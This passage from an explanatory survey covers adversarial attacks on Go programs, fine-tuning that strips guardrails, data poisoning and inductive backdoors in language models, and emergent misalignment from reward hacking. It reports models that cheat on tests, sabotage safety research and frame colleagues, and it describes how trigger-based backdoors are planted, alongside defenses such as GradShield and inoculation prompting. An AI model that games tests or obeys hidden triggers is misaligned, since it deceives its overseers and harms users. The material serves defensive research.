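The coins were placed at random, not by an adversary, and the agent picked up some of them on its way. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. A developer who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the standard agent had half learned its task.

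Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. But developers have to know that the coin's position matters before they vary it, and Go programs had a similar weakness that their developers did not know about.

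### An opponent that plays badly and wins

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighboring stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the other player fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

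Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it:

1. They started from a network with random settings, so the opponent had no knowledge of Go.
2. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
3. To look ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as it did.
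4. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version or one with more search.

The first opponent they trained this way won by getting KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a fixed rule to prevent this and repeated the training. The new opponent used a quite different method and won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move even on expensive home computers. Training the opponent took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

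The opponent played at a novice's level against people. It earned a rank of about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. It also lost to one of the researchers, who was a novice too.

### Why KataGo lost rings of stones

In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before the tenth move. The opponent then placed a square of four stones that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded them. KataGo's stones joined into a ring, which the opponent surrounded over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that, according to Wang and colleagues, someone who had played for a few months might find. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

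David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested an explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the group's liberties, and it seems to do this by passing information along the group from point to point. Suppose a group has three liberties. If the stones form a line, the count reaches three and stops at the end. If they form a ring, the count can go around again and reach six, then nine, because the network doesn't keep track of which liberties it has already counted. It then judges the ring to be very safe when the ring is about to be captured.

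Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They took positions with a ring and changed the color of one stone, which broke the ring but hardly affected the score and left the best moves the same. Many versions of KataGo judged the original and altered positions very differently.

Other programs had the same weakness. Without any further training, the opponent won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which even the best human players almost never beat. Kellin Pelrine, an expert on the research team, did far better. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes him as an amateur player. He learned the method by studying the opponent's games, then won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on the server without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human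 professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used rings to beat several more top programs.

### Attack or generalization failure?

One can reasonably call this an attack. Nobody would have produced such an opponent by accident, because it took 2,223 days of computing on a graphics processor, all directed at a single program. The researchers also tried simple strategies, such as playing at random, playing along the edges or mirroring KataGo's moves, and none worked well once KataGo had even four search visits per move. On this view, KataGo's developers should ask who can get a copy to practice on, how much computation a successful attack takes, and whether a defense increases that amount.

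But the opponent made only legal moves and changed nothing inside KataGo. Rings very rarely turn up in normal games too, and KataGo would misjudge them whoever had built them, because self-play had produced too few for the network to learn how they differ from other groups. Seen this way, the weakness is a generalization failure, and the remedy is more varied training or a better network, which developers can pursue without considering anyone's motives.

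KataGo's failure differs from the CoinRun agent's because that agent pursued the wrong goal, whereas KataGo was still playing to win but misjudged which stones were safe. Langosco and colleagues would count this misjudgment as a failure of capability. Both agents relied on a rule that worked in nearly all of training but failed in situations that rarely came up there. The generalization reading better explains where KataGo's weakness came from, while the attack reading explains why a mistake that had almost never mattered decided 97 games in 100.

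Both readings led to the same first repair. In December 2022 Wu picked out positions from the opponent's games by hand, and KataGo began playing 0.08 percent of its self-play games from them. This was a mild form of adversarial training, and, like moving the coin, it added situations that the earlier training had lacked. By May 2023 the original opponent won none of 400 games against KataGo with search.

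The readings differ on when the repair is finished. For someone who uses KataGo to study their own games, it was nearly finished, because the program now judged most rings correctly. A security specialist would want to test the program against a new attack first. Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further against the repaired program, and the opponent then won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

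### Three defenses against newly trained opponents

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new opponents against each defended program. The first was Wu's repair, after more than twice as much of the special training. For the second, they alternated defense and attack for nine rounds, each time training KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest opponent, then training the opponent against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which mainly combines information from neighboring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

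| Defended program | New opponent's method | Visits per move | Games the opponent won | Opponent's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% | 5% |
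| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attack in the last row took a lot of computation, but most of it had gone into the original opponent, which the researchers used as a starting point. Adapting that opponent took about 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the vision transformer. The result also weakens the idea that the network's point-to-point counting fully explains the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that only plays against its own style may never discover some of its mistakes.

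*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes the gift attack, which does not involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives the opponent two stones and then tries to recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and the delay lets the opponent revive a group that had looked dead. KataGo's input includes which moves this rule forbids, so it had the information to avoid the mistake.

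The defenses did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program when it searched 512 visits won only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. More search also helped the KataGo of December 2023, whose losses to the ring opponent fell from 65 percent to 27 percent at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. However, nine rounds of defense weakened the program in normal play. With equal search, the undefended KataGo of 2022 beat the defended one in 66 percent of games, so the old version would be better for a player who never meets such an opponent.

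Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard they call human robustness. A program fails if an ordinarily skilled person, without hindsight, could take over at some point and reliably get a much better result. All the defended programs fail, since an amateur could avoid these losses almost every time.

Since then, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has reported some success with a network that mixes the two designs. Measured on 24 of the original opponent's games, the network cut that opponent's chance of success from 70 percent to 24 percent. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest caution, because every defense they tested also did well against the original opponent. David Wu says in a Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions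 correctly, but he calls the underlying issue "still unsolved". There are too many kinds of ring to cover with examples, whereas people usually grasp the idea after seeing a few.

### Searching for failures on purpose

KataGo's strong play against normal opponents did not reveal the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it. A longer search would not have reliably revealed it either. In five positions from lost games, the researchers gave the program a billion visits to find a saving move, and it chose a losing move every time.

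An adversary can therefore be useful to people who worry only about accidents, because it finds situations that random tests would take too long to reach. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, build one into training. Their example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. Let V(π, m) be the average reward that a mouse with behavior π earns in maze m. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible behavior in that maze:

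$$\text{regret}(\pi, m) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', m) - V(\pi, m)$$

Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and lies outside the corner in one training maze in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.999 points. Training that accepts anything within 0.01 of the best average has no reason to change it. Now let an adversary pick the mazes and train the mouse to limit the worst regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{m}\ \text{regret}(\pi, m)$$

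The adversary will choose mazes with the cheese somewhere else, where the mouse's regret is 1, until the mouse learns to look for cheese. Regret works better than plain reward because an adversary that only minimized reward could wall the cheese in, and the mouse would learn nothing from an unsolvable maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that gets close enough to this minimum rules out goal misgeneralization in any maze the adversary could have chosen, while training on the average does not. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than standard training but did not always avoid it. The method also requires developers to be able to create situations that reveal a wrong goal and reward the right behavior in them, so it cannot help with a danger that the simulator leaves out.

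This is a worst-case method, familiar from security, applied to a problem with no attacker. The paper shares one author, Michael Dennis, with the first KataGo study and another, David Krueger, with the coin experiment. In this area, the division between accidents and attacks does not seem to have stopped researchers from borrowing a useful idea.

Other researchers now search for failures in similar ways. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks for game situations where an agent goes wrong and, unlike the KataGo attack, doesn't need to train an opponent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests whether a model has learned a game's rules. It plays legal moves that are likely to provoke an illegal reply and uses random moves for comparison. *GARIP* (2026) compares several kinds of self-play by freezing each finished program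 and training a new opponent against it. In one board game, the program trained with the paper's own, more elaborate method was easier to exploit than the one trained with plain self-play. New opponents won 43 percent of games against the first and 25 percent against the second.

### Does a board game overstate the danger?

A skeptic can object that real attackers rarely have such favorable conditions. Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo that never changed, and they could lose as many games as their computing power allowed. Someone who wants to make a self-driving car crash can't practice on public roads for months without anyone noticing, and the manufacturer may update the software in the meantime. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

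The objection is right that the win rates are weak evidence of how often other systems will fail. But an attacker can practice on a copy and need only succeed once on the real system. Pelrine learned the method from games against one program and used it on others whose inner workings he could not examine. Go also favored the defenders in some ways. The attacker could only make legal moves, and the program was far better than any human and had trained entirely through contests. Engineers should therefore worry more about a system that outsiders can download or query freely than about one they can seldom test.

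*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports similar evidence from software security, in contests where one side repaired vulnerable programs and the other kept attacking them. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. The rounds were part of continuing contests, so they are not 117 independent trials, and not every attacker gets to read the repair.

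Results for language models are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attacking and defending models against each other, and the defenders improved fairly steadily at resisting planted instructions in tests not used in training. Attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had practiced on. But KataGo had also improved over nine rounds, and it beat all but the latest opponents from those rounds before losing to a new one trained against the finished program.

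## Fine-tuning: harmless data and poisoned data that cause the same damage

KataGo's weakness came from its own training games, which nobody had tampered with. Language models learn from many more sources. A company that has finished a model often lets customers train it further on a smaller set of their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. A school might upload its lesson plans so that the model explains things as its teachers do. The company runs the training, and the school gets a private version of the model.

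A customer's fine-tuned version of a model may have lost some of its guardrails. The customer may have wanted this, or someone may have slipped bad examples into the data. It can also happen when every example is harmless and nobody intended harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested both deliberate and accidental damage in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. A year later, lead author Xiangyu Qi also led a comparison of the safety and security traditions.

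### Ten bad examples or an ordinary dataset

The experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI fine-tuned for customers, and a small version of Llama 2, which anyone could download. After each round of fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model 330 harmful requests of kinds that OpenAI's and Meta's rules prohibited. GPT-4 scored how harmful each answer was, from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5, before and after fine-tuning.

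| Training data | Number of examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 10 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 100 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| A new, completely obedient persona | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | Thousands | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Everyday instructions (Dolly) | Thousands | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

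The persona examples contained no harmful content. They taught the model that it had a new name and always obeyed, and showed it carrying out innocent requests, such as writing something funny about cats. Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets that many developers have used to make models more helpful.

Ordinary data did much less damage than the two attacks, which took only ten examples each. The attack that used harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the accidental damage is harder to notice. A company that fine-tunes a tutoring chatbot for teenagers may trust the original guardrails and never check whether they still work.

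Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the accidental damage. The model may forget its safety training as it learns other things, or training it to be helpful may work against its training to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites later research that found safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, thousands of examples of immediate answers could weaken a model's tendency to start with a refusal.

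### Screening the data

The obvious defense is to check customers' data for harmful content. OpenAI already did so in 2023, but its check flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples. Three general-purpose moderation tools flagged between 4 and 17 of the requests and between 17 and 27 of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when given the usage rules, so better screening could have stopped this attack. But none of these tools, including GPT-4, flagged the persona examples.

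No content screen can prevent the damage from ordinary data, because the data contains nothing harmful to detect. The damage also depends on the training settings. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca with higher learning rates and smaller batches, the same examples generally did more harm. Screening the examples alone can't reveal which settings someone will use.

An attacker can exploit this by choosing ordinary examples that do unusual damage. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that did so. One picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, and the other needed only 100 unusual examples from harmless datasets.

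GradShield screens each example for its effect on the model's safety instead of its content. Let θ stand for the model's weights, L for its loss on one training example, and S for a safety score. The score compares two ways of starting an answer to a harmful request: "I", which usually leads to a refusal, and "Sure". In the simplest kind of training, each step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that lowers the loss. The effect on safety is then approximately

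$$S(\theta - \eta\nabla L) - S(\theta) \approx -\eta\,(\nabla L \cdot \nabla S)$$

so an example with a large positive product ∇L · ∇S makes the model less safe. Suppose a model has two weights and ∇S = (2, −1). For an example with ∇L = (0.5, −1), the product is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the safety score by about 0.02. For an example with ∇L = (1, 2), the product is 0, so training on it leaves the score almost unchanged. The calculation doesn't depend on what the example says or why someone included it.

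A company using GradShield first fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests it. If the model passes, the customer gets it. Otherwise, the company removes the most damaging examples and trains again, and it rejects the job if no version passes. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the resulting models complied with fewer than 6 percent of harmful requests and still did their ordinary tasks well.

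David Wagner, a security researcher who helped bypass ten detectors of adversarial images, also helped develop GradShield, which defends against accidents as well as attacks. But GradShield relies on a safety test, and an attacker may be able to fool that test with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular cue, called the trigger, sets off. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests with three nonsense words added to each, mixed with 100 examples of refusals. The model then gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 percent of test requests without the three words and 63.3 percent of those with them. Hu and colleagues explicitly leave backdoors out of their threat model.

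### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that models fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Their training examples were programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the users had not asked for and the answers did not mention.

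Emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary loss of guardrails. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the affected model can still refuse direct requests for harm while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. A test that uses only harmful requests could therefore miss the problem.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One group of models trained on secure answers to the same programming tasks. Another trained on the same insecure answers, but the users said they wanted flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues concluded that the flaws alone were not enough to cause broad misalignment and that the apparent intent behind them mattered. An assistant seems malicious when it secretly gives people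 dangerous code, but not when a teacher has asked for that code.

GPT-4o trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of open-ended questions. The rate rose to 65 percent when the researchers reworded the prompts to suggest programming. The effect varies between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), insecure code made one model worse on all six tests, with deception rising by 23.1 percentage points, but the paper cites an experiment in which Qwen3-32B did not become misaligned.

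Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. A reviewer would have had no reason to remove these answers, but the model also became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

Betley and colleagues also showed that an attacker could hide emergent misalignment behind a trigger. Tan and colleagues built a training set with 6,000 insecure answers to prompts that contained a marker and 6,000 secure answers to prompts without it. The model trained on it gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and behaved well otherwise, so a customer who tested it without knowing the marker would have seen nothing wrong.

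A hidden trigger can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues revisited the classroom control and found that training on it did make GPT-4.1 misaligned, but mainly when a prompt resembled the training data. When the prompt included a note that the answer was for a class, 7.1 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the note. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3 percent. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and compare it to a backdoor that nobody planted. An outsider who discovered the cue could exploit it in the same way as an attacker who had planted one.

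### Old bird names and inductive backdoors

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The training data was harmless, but the model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

A museum that digitized its old bird guides could cause this without meaning to, but someone who can predict the generalization can also cause it deliberately. In another experiment, the examples were 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, among about 3,000 ordinary answers. Each detail was harmless and true of many people. The model normally behaved like an ordinary assistant, but a formatting instruction that the 90 examples shared made it take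 on Hitler's persona. Dubiński and colleagues report that it then gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11 percent of open-ended questions.

An ordinary backdoor's training data contains both the trigger and the behavior, but in what Betley and colleagues call an inductive backdoor, the model infers them by generalizing. One model was trained on the goals of the friendly robot in the later *Terminator* films. When a prompt set the year to 1984, the year in which the first film takes place, the model adopted the opposite goals, those of that film's killer robot.

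Here the attacker chooses training data because of how the model will extend its pattern to new cases, so the result is both misgeneralization and manipulation. Content screening fails because the examples are harmless. Searching the data for a trigger can also fail, since the trigger may not be in it.

Defenses against ordinary backdoors may not work against inductive ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes internal features that several kinds of backdoor have in common. The researchers could adjust these features to control backdoors that produced harmful answers, unnecessary refusals or biased opinions. But when they reproduced an inductive backdoor in a small model, the shared features were barely active, and adjusting them did not reliably stop the behavior. The features that did control it were specific to its subject,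 so a defender would have to know what to look for.

The practical danger is uncertain. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker bird-name effect in models that anyone can download, and an attacker has to guess how a particular model will generalize. But an attacker who can fine-tune a copy of the model can test those guesses in advance, much as the KataGo researchers practiced against a frozen program.

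### Clean data does not always dilute the poison

A few bad examples can damage a model even when they are mixed with many good ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data.

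The same researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data, so a large dataset offers developers little protection. But a model can easily learn to produce gibberish, and further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

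Clean data can even strengthen the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning*, using the old bird names. They added the name Michael to 600 requests to name a bird and paired each with an archaic answer. After training on these alone, two small models gave answers with a 19th-century character to at most 10 percent of general questions that mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from people with other names, paired with bird names still in use. The figure rose to 71.9 percent for one model and 77.3 percent for the other, but stayed low when the questions mentioned other names.

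Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose the strength of the old-fashioned behavior is 3a + b, where a is the weight the model gives to the task of naming a bird and b is the weight it gives to the name Michael. The task counts three times as much because it takes up more of the prompt. Every poisoned example has both features and calls for a strength of 1, so

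$$3a + b = 1$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training tends to prefer small weights, and the pair with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. A question that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with birds then gets a strength of only 0.1. The clean examples have the task without the name and call for a strength of 0, which adds

$$3a = 0$$

Now a = 0 and b = 1, so the name alone produces the full behavior. The model has learned from the clean examples that the behavior depends on the name.

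A company that tested the 600 poisoned examples separately would therefore conclude that they were nearly harmless. The clean examples are harmless too, and an honest customer could add them for good reasons. The damage comes from combining the two, so neither a content screen nor a separate test of each batch will reveal it. The same thing happened in an image classifier, so the effect isn't limited to language models. Clean examples had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the poisoned ones, while unrelated instructions weakened the hidden behavior but did not eliminate it.

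### Broad misalignment without an attacker

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* that emergent misalignment could arise without poisoned data. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks with tests it could pass without solving the task. Passing tests this way is reward hacking, the problem that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a robot that covers up a mess.

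After the models learned to cheat on the tests, they also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged research on AI safety. Further training on conversations removed the misalignment from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some evaluations where the model worked as an agent. The damage was accidental in the sense that it came from flawed tests, but a contractor could cause the same damage by supplying flawed tests on purpose.

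In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to. One measure of misalignment was whether the model would fabricate a compliance violation to frame a human colleague.

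The setting was somewhat artificial because Jose and Stastny, like the Anthropic researchers, used the model's instructions to tell it about the possible cheats. Real training may offer fewer hints, but it also includes far more tasks, and a few badly written tests are enough to reward cheating.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

The Anthropic study's most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This is a form of inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in October 2025. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training examples, and leave it out when people use the model.

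Tan and colleagues illustrate the method by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When tested without that instruction, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. They think this works because the model can already follow the instruction, which makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's default behavior less. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used the same idea to teach a model to be playful without making it brief.

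To counter emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The same instruction did little against the backdoor with the 6,000 marked examples, but it worked when they added that the model was evil only if the prompt contained an unusual marker. They had to suspect that there was a trigger, but they didn't have to name the marker or know which examples were poisoned.

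Inoculation prompting came out of AI safety research, and its inventors tested it on both accidents and attacks in the same paper. Anthropic reported that the technique reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent and began using it to train its Claude models. Jose and Stastny confirmed the benefit but noted that another group had found none in the models it tested.

They also tried to give a model the same protection in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The model then expressed this view, even under pressure, but it still became misaligned after it learned to cheat, and more so than models not trained on the documents. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor predictor of how it will generalize.

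The drawback of inoculation prompting is that the training instruction can become a trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated a model against the Hitler persona, it rarely gave Hitler's name without a special instruction. With the inoculation prompt, it gave the name almost every time, compared with 31 percent for a model without inoculation. Some harmless instructions that shared a few words with the prompt also triggered the persona, as did some with the opposite meaning.

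These models learned from answers that other systems or people had written. In Anthropic's setting, a model learned from its own answers and reasoned before giving them. Both differences seem to help. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6 percent of the time after learning from its own answers, and 21.6 percent after learning from another model's. Adding written reasoning to the training data also reduced the problem for a different model. Companies that train models this way still face some risk, though probably less than the Hitler experiment suggests.

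Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, improved the method by leaving some examples out of the inoculation. They set aside 5 percent of the data as clean examples, repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training, and gave them various ordinary instructions. The rest got the inoculation prompt. Across six combinations of models and behaviors, the unwanted behavior leaked into ordinary use less than with the original method, and the models kept more of what they were supposed to learn. The clean group has to be free of bad examples, because including them increased the leakage.

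This improvement relies on the same kind of contrast that strengthened the bird-name backdoor. Training on bad examples with the inoculation prompt and clean examples without it teaches a model to link the bad behavior to the prompt. Clarke and colleagues found that such a mixture raised one model's misalignment under the prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 percent and left it unchanged under a normal instruction. That may be a good tradeoff for a company that worries about accidents, since ordinary users will seldom type the prompt, but a company that expects attackers has to keep them from using the prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest tying the behavior to a password, which the company could delete from users' requests.

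### Mixing in good examples

Developers can also mix examples of good behavior into a customer's data. In Qi and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, mixing 100 examples of refusals with 100 harmful examples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 23.0 percent. With the harmless Alpaca dataset, 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but 1,000 did no better. Mixing therefore helps with both harmful and harmless data but doesn't fully restore the guardrails. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), simple mixing often needs a lot of safety data. The survey also describes a version that needs less of it, in which the company attaches a secret string to its safety examples and later adds the same string to every user's prompt. The string then triggers safe behavior through a kind of backdoor, a technique taken from attackers.

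Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared mixing with four other defenses that a company could apply to customers' fine-tuning jobs. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment whether or not the customer intended any harm. Their best version of mixing chooses the extra examples by comparing two models, one aligned and one misaligned. Each example gets the score

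$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where L is a model's loss on the example and ε is a small number that prevents extreme scores. If the aligned model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned model's is 1.5, the score is about 0.5, while a misaligned loss of 1.1 gives only 0.1. High-scoring examples are the ones a misaligned model finds hardest to imitate, so learning them should pull the model away from misalignment.

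In the tests on bad legal advice, 25.3 percent of a small model's answers to general questions were misaligned without a defense. This fell to 16.5 percent with inoculation prompting and to 0.8 percent with the selected examples, which added 5 percent to the data. Two of the other defenses also worked well but interfered with honest customers' training. One penalized any departure from the original model, which kept the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols. The other pushed the model in an "evil" direction during training so that it would learn to compensate, but this ruined reinforcement learning on math problems.

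These results come from general questions, which can miss misalignment in a model trained on a mix of harmful and harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers were misaligned under the usual test. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, 25 percent were misaligned. With only 20 percent insecure code, the figure was still 22.3 percent. Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing. After 10,000 such examples, about 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned when the model was asked for the Python format. It is not known whether training on the examples selected by Kaczér and colleagues would also leave misalignment that such a cue can trigger.

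### Origins, audits and the reach of each defense

Provenance checks verify where data came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. Security engineers use similar checks for software. Provenance checks on training data could stop an outsider from adding poisoned documents to a trusted collection, or help trace a bad contractor. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied this risk less than poisoning of the public web. But provenance checks don't catch harmful data that an honest source supplies by accident, so Audubon's book would pass.

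The last chance to catch a problem is to test the fine-tuned model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) assigns this testing to an AI agent that can read the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, and design tests to suit the data. Alignment researchers had already explored such agents, and the paper adapts them to catch attackers. The agent detected half of the malicious fine-tuning jobs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, it would catch about 5 and raise about 100 false alarms, so people would have to review its findings.

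The table shows which kinds of damage each defense can be expected to prevent. "Narrow fault" means training on data with a specific flaw, such as insecure code, that makes a model broadly misaligned.

| Defense | Main developers | Ordinary data | Narrow fault | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening content | AI companies | No | Only if the fault is visible | Only if the examples look harmful |
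| Screening by effect (GradShield) | Security researchers | Yes | If the safety test detects it | No |
| Provenance checks | Security engineers | No | Only if the source is suspect | Only if the source is suspect |
| Mixing in good examples | Both communities | Partly | Yes, but may leave a cue | Can make it stronger |
| Inoculation prompting | AI safety researchers | Little to inoculate against | Usually, but may leave a cue | Yes, if the prompt mentions a trigger |
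| Testing afterwards | Both communities | Yes | If the questions suit the data | Seldom |

The division between accidents and attacks has influenced defenses for fine-tuning less than those for cars or robots. Qi and colleagues studied both causes from the start, and within months later researchers were applying defenses built for one to the other, in both directions. Some defenses still cover only one cause. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how well models' guardrails survive fine-tuning, describes several that prepare a model for malicious training and one meant for harmless training. In its tests, that last defense showed no measurable benefit even against harmless training, so its main problem was not that it covered only one cause.

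The largest gap is in the last column, mostly for technical reasons. A tester can't try every possible cue, and a model that misbehaves only in rare situations will pass most tests whether an attacker planted the cue or the model picked it up by accident. Dubiński and colleagues could find their cues because they knew what was in the training data. A company that runs fine-tuning for customers has their training data and can write test questions that resemble it. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have the data and has to rely on whoever trained the model.

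## AI agents: hidden instructions and honest mistakes

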